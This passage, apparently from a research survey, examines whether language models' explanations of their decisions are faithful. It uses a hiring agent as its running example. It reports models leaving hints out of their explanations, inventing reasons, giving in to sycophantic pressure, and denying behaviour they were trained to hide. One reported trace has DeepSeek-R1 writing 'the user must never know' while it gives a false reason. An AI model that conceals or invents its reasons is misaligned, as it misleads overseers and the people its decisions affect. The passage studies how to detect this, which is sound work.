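averaged over the questions. With a professor's hint and $k=16$, Google's small model gemma-3-4b-it came close to 0.9, while two Llama models stayed below 0.5. With hints in metadata or in a pattern of black squares, extra samples made little difference. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness with the professor hint was only incompleteness.

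However, this measure can give a high score to a model that rarely mentions the hint. A model that mentioned it in 13 per cent of its traces on every question would score about 0.89 at $k=16$, since $1-0.87^{16}\approx 0.89$. The employer reads only one explanation, so the 13 per cent rate is the relevant figure.

Their other argument is stronger. They used a statistical method that separates direct from indirect effects, and found that a hint can change the answer partly through the trace, even when the trace never mentions the hint. For example, a hint might lead the model to think of considerations that favour option B, which might then lead it to answer B. The trace would then give the model's reasons truthfully but omit the hint, which also helped decide the answer. An omission therefore shows that a trace is an incomplete explanation, but not that what it contains is false.

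### Whether newer models still follow hints

A planted-influence test needs a model that follows hints, and Anthropic has suggested that its newer models mostly don't. Anthropic publishes a report called a system card with each new model. The card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 states that Opus 4 uses such hints much less than earlier models did, and "in some settings essentially not at all". When Opus 4 did use them, it disclosed them about as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. Later cards described the tests as unworkable on recent models because those models no longer showed the behaviour the tests relied on.

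A July 2026 replication contradicts this. It tested thirty models, ten of them from Anthropic, with the six kinds of hint from Chen and colleagues' study. Every model sometimes followed wrong hints. The newer Claude models followed them less often than the older ones, but far more often than "essentially not at all". Claude Fable 5 followed them most often of the ten Anthropic models. An Anthropic researcher had pointed out the mistake in the cards.

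The kind of hint seems to explain part of the disagreement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost entirely ignored a user's mistaken opinion, but it was much more likely to follow code that seemed to leak the grader's answer. It also followed a visual mark next to the wrong option on 24 per cent of the questions. Anthropic's original statement about Opus 4, which was qualified with "in some settings", could be accurate, but the broader statement in the later cards is not.

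The replication also compared wrong hints with right ones. All thirty models disclosed wrong hints more often, by a median of 34 percentage points. Some of this gap comes from the test itself, because a right hint can only change an answer that the model first got wrong, and the model might have found the right answer by itself on a second attempt, with no influence to disclose. Excluding every question that a model ever got right without the hint reduced the median gap to 19 points, but every model still disclosed wrong hints more often. The figures for right hints are less certain than those for wrong ones because most models got few questions wrong, often only a few dozen.

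An earlier experiment points the same way. Young reports that Cornish and Rogers (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints in logic puzzles 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent of the time. This is probably because a model can justify a right answer without mentioning the hint, whereas a wrong hint conflicts with the model's own working and gives it something to comment on. Young's hints all pointed to wrong answers, so his rates probably overstate how often the same models would disclose a helpful hint. The employer's agent is therefore least likely to disclose an improper influence when the decision is also easy to justify on proper grounds, as it is when an applicant really does lack experience.

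The replication did not reproduce Chen and colleagues' figures for DeepSeek-R1. The model followed wrong hints far less often, and nobody has explained why. It also appeared far more faithful, but the choice of judge probably explains much of that difference. Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024, found much less disclosure than the much newer Claude Opus 4.8 did in the same transcripts, and its figure was close to the original. The transcripts have no correct labels, so it is unclear which judge is right. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models stood out for following wrong hints often and rarely disclosing them. However, users see only summaries of these models' traces, and a summary may drop a mention that the full trace contains.

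### Confabulation in people

Psychologists used planted influences on people long before anyone tried them on language models. In one of the best-known experiments, recounted in Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. When asked for their reasons, they described nonexistent differences between the stockings, which was a confabulation, and none of them mentioned position, which was an omission.

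Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of faces and asked them to choose one from each pair. They then secretly swapped the chosen face for the other one and asked people to explain their choice. People noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps when they happened. In the other cases, many gave detailed and confident reasons for a choice they had not made. The researchers called this choice blindness. The design is well suited to studying confabulation because experimenters can tell that reasons for choosing the other face are invented, even if they don't know why someone chose the original. In later experiments on moral and political attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps.

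Wu repeated the experiment with the kind of task people do to train language models. Fifty participants picked the better of two AI-written responses in each of twenty trials. In four of those trials, the next page presented the rejected response as their choice and asked them to justify it. They noticed 9 per cent of the swaps. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the rejected response, which described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

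Forty per cent of participants showed some form of awareness of the swaps, in many cases only in a questionnaire at the end, and some of the justifications described the response the participant had originally chosen. So even with people, it is hard to tell whether someone who defends the wrong choice failed to notice the swap or noticed it and said nothing.

### Choice blindness in models

Wu then put fifteen language models through a similar procedure. Each model read two responses, chose one and gave its reasons. A second message followed, in one of three versions:

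- In the choice-blindness condition, the message calmly credited the model with the opposite choice ("Great, so you preferred Response A") and asked it to elaborate.
- In the sycophancy condition, the message named the model's choice correctly, but insisted that the other response was much better and urged the model to reconsider.
- In the control condition, the message used the calm wording with the correct choice.

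Each model judged 200 pairs in each condition. When the message misstated their choice, nine of the fifteen models accepted the mistake in at most 1.5 per cent of trials, while the other six did so in 4.1 to 33 per cent. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 called Response A unhelpful and repetitive and chose B. When it was then told that it had preferred A, it praised A for addressing the request directly and criticised B as confusing.

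The low rates don't show that these models know their own choices better than people do, because the models could reread their first replies, including the choice and the reasons, in the transcript. Wu's human participants had no such record. For a closer comparison, Wu ran a further condition in which the first reply contained only the letter of the chosen response. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate then rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent. Three other models also became significantly more likely to accept the mistake, one became less likely, and six still detected it almost perfectly. Wu's summary, that blindness "surges" once the reasoning is gone, fits DeepSeek-R1 better than the group. Even in this condition, the letter was still in the transcript, so a model that accepted the wrong one was contradicting a record it could read.

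When pressured in the sycophancy condition, by contrast, the models switched to the user's preferred response in a median of 91.4 per cent of trials, counting only the thirteen models that received the correct version of the prompt. Switching is not in itself confabulation, because a model that changes its mind isn't misreporting its earlier choice. But it suggests that a model that accepts a wrong description of its choice in the choice-blindness trials may be deferring to the user rather than failing to notice the mistake. Wu's experiment can't distinguish these explanations. In either case, the model goes on to give reasons for a preference it never expressed.

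### Tampering with a model's own words

*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested whether models notice a change to their own words while they are still writing. Whenever a model produced the word "the", the software replaced it with an unrelated word, such as "scarf" or "canoe", and the model had to continue from the altered text. Nineteen open-weight models each answered 100 simple questions with each of 101 substitutes, for 10,100 trials per model. A jury of three language models judged the replies.

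The altered words made 62 to 97 per cent of replies, depending on the model, incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word. The share of replies that remarked on a word being out of place ranged from 1 to 46 per cent. Fewer than 0.1 per cent of replies overall, and at most 1.3 per cent for any model, stated that someone had substituted a word. When the models explained the odd word, they usually invented an innocent cause. After "scarf" kept appearing in its answer, Gemma 3 27B claimed that it had been trying to be playful. One Qwen model apologised for "rowboat" and supplied the phrase it had supposedly meant to write, while another blamed "doormat" on a mistake in the user's question.

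Cetoli also measured the models' surprisal, which is high when a model gives a token a low probability:

$$s_t=-\ln p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

For all nineteen models, average surprisal was 0.06 to 0.54 higher in the eight tokens after a swap than in an undisturbed answer, so the typical token became about 6 to 42 per cent less likely. Cetoli takes this to mean that every model registers the interference internally but almost none can report it.

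A rise in surprisal doesn't show that a model represents the nonsensical word as someone else's, because any text becomes harder to predict after such a word, whoever put it there. If the model doesn't represent it that way, "my mistake" is a confabulation rather than a lie, because the model is presenting a guess as a memory of what it meant to write. The guess is sensible, since typing errors are common in the text that models learn from and secret substitutions are very rare. The procedure also made an accurate report difficult, because the software kept replacing "the" in any sentence where a model tried to describe the problem.

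The models in this test were fairly small, with at most 72 billion parameters, and nobody asked them what had happened. In Lindsey's experiment with a forced word, Claude Opus 4.1 typically disowned the word when he asked about it. But a direct question doesn't always help. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) warned four large open-weight models that someone might have edited their reasoning traces, then asked whether this had happened. Half the traces had been altered, so guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. The models usually did only slightly better than that, and often not significantly better, even when the researchers had deleted the second half of a trace or replaced it with another model's work. They detected changes to other models' traces about as well as changes to their own.

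When told that someone had inserted a step unrelated to the problem, the models identified it in 42.5 to 89.5 per cent of cases, compared with low single-digit percentages for a deleted or reworded step. Napa and colleagues conclude that the models have a general ability to recognise odd reasoning but no particular familiarity with their own. An agent like this could read a plausible reason that someone else had put in its trace and report it as its own, with no indication that the report was false.

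### When an invented reason may be a lie

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, planted the cause of an answer in the model's reasoning trace and then asked for an explanation. They gave three models requests such as "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century", each with one item that appears in over 99 per cent of ordinary answers, in this case Einstein. They then added a reason to omit that item to the trace, as if the model had written it. Some reasons were mild, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. Others were extreme, such as that Einstein was human and "I hate human". With an extreme reason in the trace, DeepSeek-R1 still named the expected item in 26.4 per cent of its answers, and two Qwen3 models did so in about 8 per cent.

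Hao and colleagues then asked the models why the item was missing. Qwen3-235B admitted the planted, extreme reason in 17.9 per cent of its replies, DeepSeek-R1 in 5.1 per cent and Qwen3-8B in 1 per cent. Otherwise, the models tended to give respectable but unrelated reasons, such as a wish to represent a range of fields. The admission rates may be somewhat too low, especially for DeepSeek-R1, because the researchers seem to have asked the question after every altered trace, including those where the model had named the item after all.

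The case that the models lied is stronger here than in the experiments with swapped choices and words, because the planted reason was in each model's own trace. At least some of the models could still read that trace when they replied. One reply that admitted the influence described an emotionally charged instruction in a section that the user could not see. By Hollinsworth and colleagues' first criterion, a model that has such a trace in its context and gives a different reason is knowingly saying something false.

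Hao and colleagues also examined Qwen3-8B's internal states while it wrote its invented explanations. These states correlated with directions that researchers associate with certain traits. The correlation was strongest for sycophancy, at 0.56, compared with 0.44 for "evil" and 0.41 for dishonesty. This is weak evidence of lying, because dishonesty had the lowest correlation of the three and the main analysis doesn't compare these explanations with honest ones. The same correlations might appear whenever the model gives a sycophantic answer.

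The pattern of admissions is more informative. Qwen3-235B gave the planted reason in 70.9 per cent of its replies when the reason was mild, but in only 17.9 per cent when it was extreme. It could evidently find a reason in its trace and report it, so a lack of access doesn't explain why it so rarely reported the embarrassing one. The comparison resembles Hollinsworth and colleagues' method of removing a pressure to see whether the answer changes. But a sudden outburst of hatred also looks out of place in an otherwise ordinary trace, and the model may have treated it, correctly, as not its own reason. To rule this out, researchers would need to find cases in which a model wrote an equally embarrassing reason by itself, acted on it, and then gave a different one.

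## What it takes for an explanation to survive questioning

An employer who doubts "too little experience" can press the agent about it. If the agent repeats the explanation whatever the employer says, its persistence is no evidence for the explanation, because it would have persisted with a false one too. If it apologises and agrees with every suspicion, its agreement is no evidence against the explanation either. An explanation survives questioning only if the agent does all of the following:

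- keeps the true claims in the explanation under pressure
- gives up the false ones
- rejects false accusations

Suppose the applicant's experience and postcode affected the decision but her age did not, and the agent said, "I rejected her for too little experience, and nothing else mattered." Under questioning, the agent should stand by the first claim, withdraw the second, and deny that her age mattered. The employer has to judge each claim separately instead of giving one overall verdict, because the agent should hold firm on some points and give way on others.

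The agent also has to tell pressure from evidence. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) defines the two ways to get this wrong on factual questions, for which researchers set the right answer in advance. A model is sycophantic if it adopts a different answer merely because the user insists on it, since insistence doesn't change the right answer. If the user supplies a document that supports a different answer, that answer becomes the right one, and a model that keeps its original answer is stubborn. For the screening agent, "I don't believe you" is pressure, while a record showing that it invited the same applicant when the postcode was different is evidence.

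Stubbornness and surrender leave the employer equally ignorant, as Bayes' theorem shows. Let $I$ mean that the postcode influenced the decision, and $A$ that the agent admits it did. Then

$$\frac{P(I\mid A)}{P(\text{not }I\mid A)}=\frac{P(A\mid I)}{P(A\mid \text{not }I)}\times\frac{P(I)}{P(\text{not }I)}$$

The odds after the admission equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, the middle fraction. Its denominator is the rate of false admissions, in which an agent agrees that a factor influenced it when the factor was absent or had no effect. If an agent admits everything, the ratio is one and its admissions don't change the odds. Denials from an agent that denies everything don't change them either. To measure the ratio, researchers need some cases where they know the factor influenced the agent and some where they know it didn't.

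### Kinds of question

The employer can put the same suspicion to the agent in several ways, which differ in what they can expose.

| Kind of question | Example | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Open "why" | "Why did you reject her?" | An omission, if the employer already knows a factor that mattered |
| "Why not X" | "Why didn't you mention her nursing diploma?" | An invented reason for leaving something out |
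| Leading accusation | "You rejected her because of her postcode, didn't you?" | A factor the agent left out but will admit to |
| Accusation with a false premise | "You marked her down for her criminal record", when she has none | A readiness to admit anything |
| Confrontation with evidence | "You invited her when I changed the postcode. Why?" | Stubbornness, or a new invented reason |
| The same question to separate copies | "Why did you reject her?", put to ten runs of the agent | Reasons that the agent makes up afresh each time |

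An open question doesn't suggest an answer, so a factor the agent names in response is stronger evidence than one it merely agrees to. But open questions are poor at bringing out omissions, since models often leave planted influences out of their reasoning. A leading accusation names the suspected factor, so it is better at bringing out omissions, but the agent's agreement is weaker evidence.

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, measured how much it matters whether the user names an answer. The experiments used short factual questions and mostly small open models. Tran split each follow-up message into what the user did (ask again, agree or object) and any answer the user supplied. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave 81 wrong answers that it repeated when asked again. Further asking corrected two of them, and neither a fresh conversation nor an offer to abstain corrected any. When the user stated the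 right answer, the model corrected 75 to 95 per cent of them, depending on the wording. When the user stated a plausible wrong answer, many right answers became wrong. Saying only "I think that's wrong" unsettled right answers but hardly ever corrected wrong ones.

If an employer accuses a hiring agent of penalising an applicant for their postcode, the agent may agree whether or not it is true. The employer can check for this by also making accusations that are certainly false. If the agent admits to penalising a criminal record that the applicant doesn't have, its admission about the postcode is only weak evidence that the postcode affected its decision.

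Confronting an agent with evidence is useful when it denies everything. At the UK AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (*Did you lie?*, 2026) trained models to have a hidden behaviour and deny it. One model treated its user as female. It translated "I went to the bakery" into French with feminine endings, but when the user asked whether it believed them to be male or female, it said it had no information. The denial sounds reasonable until the user compares it with the translation. Because the researchers trained these models to conceal things, the results show that such denials are possible, not that they are common.

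The employer questions separate copies by saving the conversation up to the verdict and starting several runs from that point. The copies can't see each other's answers. If one cites experience, another a missing certificate and a third a gap in employment, no more than one of them has given the complete reason. If they agree, they may still all be wrong, because they share the same training and transcript. In Tran's fresh conversations, for example, the model repeated its factual error each time.

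Rewording a question can expose similar inconsistency. Nobody had trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to have a hidden objective, but it said yes when Cooney and colleagues asked whether it had one. It said no when they changed "hidden" to "secret".

### What an admission is worth

Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, compared what models mention unprompted with what they admit when asked. Mehta ran 9,154 trials on eleven models in December 2025. Each question in the main experiment had a hint that pointed to a wrong option, such as a tag marking that option as verified or a remark that a user who is usually right believed it. When told only to think step by step, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7 per cent of trials. When Mehta then asked whether they had noticed any hints and whether the hints had influenced them, in 99.4 per cent of trials the models said they had noticed.

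In another part of the experiment, Mehta instructed the models beforehand to check each question for hints and report any they found. They reported the hint every time. But when Mehta gave the same instruction with questions that had no hint, the models "reported" one in 150 of 220 trials, or 68.2 per cent. The likelihood ratio for a report is therefore

$$\frac{1.00}{0.682}\approx 1.47$$

Suppose an employer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a question contains a hint, which is odds of 0.25 to 1. If the model then reports a hint, the odds rise only to about 0.37 to 1, or 27 per cent, even though the report sounds like a confession.

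The perfect reporting rate did not recur in Mehta's further experiments, where the models reported hints in 85 to 90 per cent of trials in one and 86.4 per cent in another. At 86.4 per cent, the ratio falls to 1.27, and a reported hint raises the employer's probability only from 20 to 24 per cent. A reply with no mention of a hint would change it more, lowering it from 20 to about 10 per cent, because models would give such a reply in 13.6 per cent of trials with a hint and 31.8 per cent of trials without one.

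All these figures depend on how Mehta identified a report. A program searched the replies for words including "hint", "metadata" and "notice", so it would have counted a model that obeyed the instruction and wrote "I see no hints" as reporting one. Some of the false reports did claim hints that weren't there. For example, Claude Opus 4 described the phrasing of an ordinary question about the largest mammal, and the option "Blue Whale", as potential hints. But nobody checked the labels by hand, so the share of mistakes is unknown. If half of the 150 false reports were really denials, the false-report rate would be 34 per cent, the ratio would be 2.9, and a report would raise the employer's 20 per cent to 42 per cent.

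The 99.4 per cent figure has other problems. Mehta gives no matching figure for questions without a hint, so readers can't calculate how strongly a "yes" to the follow-up indicates that a model had noticed one. The 68.2 per cent applies to the earlier instruction, not to this question. The hint was also still in the conversation when Mehta asked about it, so a model could have found it then by rereading. The experiment therefore can't distinguish models that had seen the hint and chosen not to report it, as Mehta concludes, from models that found it only when asked to look.

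A model can also notice a hint without being influenced by it. Mehta's follow-up asked about both noticing and influence in one message, and the 99.4 per cent figure covers only noticing. In the main experiment, the models chose the hinted option in just 22 per cent of trials. In one of the other trials, a tag claimed that GDP stood for "General Development Plan". Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the right answer without mentioning the tag, and later said it had seen the tag and disregarded it. If the tag had no effect on the answer, a faithful explanation could leave it out.

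The most important trials for self-explanation are the 382 in which a model chose the hinted option without mentioning the hint. Mehta classifies 65 of these as admitted in the follow-up and 317 as denied. These figures are hard to reconcile with the reported 99.4 per cent admission rate, which implies only about 33 denials in the whole main experiment. The classification may have counted denials of influence, while the 99.4 per cent counted admissions of noticing the hint. If so, the models denied being influenced in 83 per cent of these 382 trials, and the experiment would support nearly the opposite of its headline finding. The discrepancy could also be an error.

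Mehta's results also support the concern that asking for an explanation in advance can change the decision. When the models were told to report hints, their accuracy was 27.7 per cent, compared with 43.6 per cent without the instruction. They also followed the misleading hints in 53.2 per cent of trials with the instruction and 29.5 per cent without it. Mehta did not match the questions between conditions, so harder questions may explain some of the difference.

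Cooney and colleagues measured false admissions more cleanly. They asked models yes-or-no questions about traits that nobody had trained them to have, such as inventing citations or promoting themselves. Llama 3.3 70B falsely admitted to the traits in 17.5 to 20 per cent of its answers. Two newer Qwen models did so in 0 to 2.5 per cent, or at most one of the 40 questions on each trait. The difference greatly affects how much weight an admission deserves. If a model admitted real influences only half the time but false ones 2.5 per cent of the time, the likelihood ratio would be 20, and an admission would raise a 20 per cent suspicion to 83 per cent. With a false-admission rate of 20 per cent, the same admission would raise it only to 38 per cent.

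### "Why didn't you mention Einstein?"

Hao and colleagues tested the "why not X" question by planting an extreme or a mild reason for omitting an expected item, such as Einstein, in a model's reasoning trace. The low rates of admission may be partly due to which answers the researchers followed up. They say they asked only when the model had left the item out, but they report one reply for every altered trace.

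The table gives the highest possible admission rate for each model among the answers that really left the item out, assuming every admission came from one of those answers.

| Model | Planted reason | Admitted, all replies (%) | Item still named (%) | Admitted when item left out, at most (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Extreme | 5.1 | 26.4 | 6.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Mild | 35.3 | 43.6 | 62.6 |
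| Qwen3-235B | Extreme | 17.9 | 8.1 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | Mild | 70.9 | 7.1 | 76.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Extreme | 1.0 | 7.8 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Mild | 14.2 | 13.9 | 16.5 |

The correction hardly affects the extreme reasons, but it could raise DeepSeek-R1's rate for mild ones from about a third to nearly two thirds. It also means the researchers may have accidentally asked thousands of questions with a false premise, to which the right reply was "I did mention him". The judge model had to label every reply as a disclosure, a fabrication or an evasion, so it could not record a correct rejection of the premise.

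In one published conversation, DeepSeek-R1 concealed an extreme reason that it could still read. It wrote in its new trace that it had left Einstein out because of resentment towards humanity, and that "the user must never know". It then told the user that Einstein had done his foundational work too early in the century. In a second conversation, its trace did not mention the hatred and described the omission as a deliberate provocation. A model that can still read the true reason may therefore not use it, even in its private reasoning.

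Both conversations began with a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which described the trace as private and hidden from the user. That may have encouraged concealment. If the same prompt preceded all the trials, the low rates may not apply to an agent without it. In a comparison using one model and one question, Hao and colleagues moved a planted reason for omitting Abraham Lincoln out of the trace and into the user's message. The model, DeepSeek-R1, disclosed the instruction when it could attribute it to someone else, readily explaining that it had left Lincoln out because the user told it to.

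Hao and colleagues asked for a reason only once, but further questions could have exposed the invented one. DeepSeek-R1 said that Einstein's main work, from 1905 to 1915, came too early for the list. The same list included Marie Curie, with Nobel Prizes that it dated to 1903 and 1911. A user who never saw the trace could have asked why the rule excluded Einstein but not Curie. The employer can check the reason for a rejection in the same way, by looking for applicants who had as little experience as the rejected one and still got an interview.

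### Giving way and digging in

Research on factual answers gives the clearest evidence of what happens when a questioner persists, because researchers know which answers a model should keep. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, found that the same model can be too slow to change its answer in some cases and too quick in others. The researchers, mainly at Google DeepMind, asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was correct for a city. They then gave it advice from a second, fictitious model with a stated accuracy and let it answer again. They showed the model its first answer in half the conditions and hid it in the other half.

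The model changed its answer in 13.1 per cent of trials when its first answer was visible and in 32.5 per cent when that answer was hidden. Seeing the answer made the model more confident, although it gave no new information about the city. The effect disappeared when the researchers attributed the visible answer to a different model, so it did not come from a general tendency to favour whatever answer was already shown.

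Gemma also overreacted to disagreement. If a model has confidence $p$ in its answer, and an adviser with accuracy $a$ picks the other option, its confidence should become

$$\frac{p(1-a)}{p(1-a)+(1-p)a}$$

If a model is 80 per cent confident in its answer and an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time disagrees, its confidence should fall to 63 per cent, so it should keep its answer. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, its confidence changed on average 2.58 times as much as it should have after opposing advice. A change that large would lower the model's confidence from 80 per cent to about 37 per cent, and it would switch answers. Gemma gave supporting advice almost exactly the right weight.

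An agent that behaved like this would defend its explanation too strongly because it could see that the explanation was its own, but it would also concede too much when the employer objected. The employer could reduce the first problem by showing the transcript to a fresh copy of the agent, presenting it as another model's work, and asking whether the explanation fits. The second problem is harder to avoid because adversarial questioning depends on objections.

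One sign that a model is changing its mind reasonably is that it gives up uncertain answers more readily than confident ones. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) used this to distinguish using evidence from merely complying. When a user replied with a different answer, OLMo-2 and the chat versions of Mistral and Llama 3.1 switched answers regardless of how certain they had been. The chat version of Qwen2.5 gave up nearly all of its least certain answers but only about a quarter of its most certain ones. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, Gemma also resisted more when it was more confident.

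How hard the questioner pushes also matters. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, asked six older models whether hotel reviews were genuine. The models reversed 4 to 11 per cent of their judgements when asked "Are you sure?" and 15 to 34 per cent when flatly contradicted. Most of the reversals after a contradiction changed a right answer to a wrong one. The exact rates are uncertain, because reversals on that scale would lower average accuracy by about 13 percentage points, but Jittham reports a fall of 6.3 points.

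Current models still give in to pushback, but some rarely do. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) tests models with a student who presents correct work on an engineering problem and insists it is wrong. On problems they could solve themselves, commercial models wrongly agreed with the student in 12.4 per cent of cases. The rate was 25.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 1.6 per cent for its newer Gemini 4 Argon. The benchmark tests whether models defend someone else's work, so it may understate how firmly they defend their own.

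It is good for a model to rarely give in when challenged only if it also accepts valid corrections, so *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026) scores sycophancy and stubbornness separately. GPT-4 and the two smaller versions of GPT-5 were very sycophantic but not stubborn. The full GPT-5 scored low on both, with one exception, so a model can avoid sycophancy without becoming stubborn. However, the study was small and based on two example questions.

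Polite language can make a model seem to concede when it hasn't. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, challenged 14 models with messages such as "Your reasoning is flawed" and "That's baseless". The models apologised to, praised or sided with the user in 85 per cent of replies, but kept their original claim in 65 per cent. Even when they explicitly apologised, they kept the claim in 59 per cent of replies. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8 per cent of replies, and a small DeepSeek model did so in 40 per cent. Alnasser and colleagues did not score whether the claims were true, so these rates can't show which model behaved better. They do show that the employer should treat "I'm sorry, you're right to question this" as an admission only if the agent also changes what it says about the decision.

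Conversely, a model can change its answer under questioning even when its reasoning still supports the original one. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested models with eight successive challenges after they had answered a question correctly. When asked "Are you sure?" about where tonsil tissue is found, Qwen3-32B worked through the options again in its reasoning trace and concluded that the answer was C, as before, but replied D. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, the model still reached the right answer in its trace in about half of the cases where it first switched to a wrong one in its reply. When the researchers turned the reasoning trace off, the model switched to a wrong answer more often. On one of the sets, the share of conversations in which it did so rose from 12 to 30 per cent.

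If the same thing happens with self-explanations, an agent could admit in its reply that it used the postcode while still denying it in its trace. The employer, who sees only the reply, would take this for a confession, but someone who could also read the trace would see a contradiction. The trace could itself be wrong about the original decision.

### Questioning people

Lawyers use hostile questioning to expose false testimony, but it can also make true testimony less accurate. In 2003, Zajac and Hayne questioned young children about a visit to a police station, using leading questions and expressing disbelief as a defence lawyer might. Most of the children changed at least part of their account, including some whose first account had been accurate. Valentine and Maras found in 2011 that cross-examination also made adults less accurate about an event they had watched on video. A witness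 who changes her story under such questioning may therefore have been telling the truth at first and given in to pressure, though she may also have been lying.

Liars are easier to detect when they are asked questions they have not prepared for. In 2009, Vrij and colleagues separately interviewed the members of pairs about a lunch. Some pairs had eaten together in a restaurant, while others had only agreed to say they had. On predictable questions, such as what they had done there, the liars' accounts matched about as well as the truth-tellers'. They matched less well when the interviewer asked where things were in the room or had them draw its layout. By comparing the drawings, the researchers could classify up to 80 per cent of the pairs correctly.

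Questioning separate copies of an agent resembles this method, but agreement between copies is weaker evidence. Two people who invent a restaurant will usually invent different ones, while two copies of a model may well invent the same reason because they draw on the same general knowledge. The employer should therefore ask for details that general knowledge can't supply. "Why do you value experience?" is a poor question, since any copy can answer it from hiring guides. "Which of the other rejected applicants came closest to an interview, and what held them back?" is better, because copies are less likely to agree by guessing. They could still agree by rereading the same applications, so even a detailed, consistent answer wouldn't prove how the original decision was made.

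Hostile questioning may not be the best approach. In 2013, Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the choice-blindness experiment, in which the face a participant chose is swapped for another and people defend a choice they didn't make. For some of the choices, a trained interviewer helped participants recall the moment of choosing in detail, asking how they had chosen rather than why, and without suggesting answers. With this help, participants noticed 80 per cent of the swaps, far more than people usually do without it. The interview may have improved their memory of the face rather than their knowledge of their reasons, since someone can recognise a swap without knowing why they chose as they did. But the result shows that people who give false explanations under ordinary questioning can sometimes do better with more careful questions.

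The employer could try something similar by asking the agent which documents it opened, what it compared and when it settled on a verdict, before asking for its reasons. This works with people by bringing back details they still remember but hadn't attended to. It could help with an agent only if the reasoning trace or the stored internal states still contain those details. Otherwise the agent would have to make up the steps as well as the reason, and the longer account would be more convincing without being more faithful.

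## Explanations tested as predictions

The employer can also test "too little experience" without questioning the agent further. If experience decided the case, the agent should interview an applicant who differs from the rejected one only in having five years of experience, and reject one who differs from her only in postcode. Someone who knows the explanation should then predict the agent's decisions on such cases better than someone who knows only that it rejected her. Researchers call this property counterfactual simulatability, because the explanation helps an observer simulate the model's decisions on changed versions of the original case.

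This approach gives the employer forecasts she can check by running the agent again, instead of a claim about a past computation she can't observe. Unlike a planted-influence test, it also works on models that ignore hints, since any useful model responds to the facts of a case.

### Measuring the gain

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned the idea into a score called Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG). Their procedure has five steps:

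1. The model under test decides a case and explains its decision.
2. The researchers pick a similar case as the counterfactual.
3. A model acting as the predictor reads the original case, the decision and the counterfactual, and predicts what the tested model will decide.
4. The predictor makes the prediction again, this time with the explanation as well.
5. The tested model decides the counterfactual case, and the researchers score both predictions.

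Over many cases, this gives the predictor's accuracy with and without explanations, and

$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 0.80 to 0.86, the gain is 0.06 out of a possible 0.20, so the NSG is 0.30. This means the explanations removed 30 per cent of the predictor's errors. A score of 1 means that every prediction was right with the explanations, 0 means that accuracy didn't change, and a negative score means that accuracy fell.

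Suppose the employer tests "too little experience" on 100 changed applications. Half give the applicant five years' experience and leave her postcode alone, and half move her across the river with her two years. A predictor without the explanation guesses and gets 50 per cent right. With the explanation, it predicts an interview in the first half and a rejection in the second. Its score depends on the rule that the agent actually follows:

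| The agent's actual rule | Five years, same postcode | Two years, across the river | Predictions right (%) | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five years' experience for everyone | Interview | Rejection | 100 | 1 |
| Five years on her side of the river, two on the other | Interview | Interview | 50 | 0 |
| Nobody from her side of the river | Rejection | Interview | 0 | −1 |

The same words are a full explanation in the first row, an omission in the second and a confabulation in the third. A planted-influence test that checked only whether the agent mentioned the postcode would give the same result for the last two.

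### How much explanations help

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of cases. The cases came from seven public datasets, with questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will soon leave and whom a car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Five models served as predictors, including four of the 18.

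Every model's explanations improved prediction accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. NSG scores ranged from 11 per cent for the smallest Qwen model to 37 per cent for Gemma 3 4B. GPT-5.2 scored 35 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 28 per cent. Very small models did worst, but beyond a modest size, larger models had no clear advantage. Models that reasoned for longer had no clear advantage either.

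At these scores, at least 63 per cent of the predictors' errors remain. Some of them occur because the models' answers are partly random. Mayne and colleagues estimated how well a predictor would score if it always knew the model's most likely answer. The estimate was 78 per cent for Qwen3-32B, compared with an actual score of 36, and 91 per cent for Gemma 3 27B, compared with 35. Most of the remaining errors therefore have some other cause.

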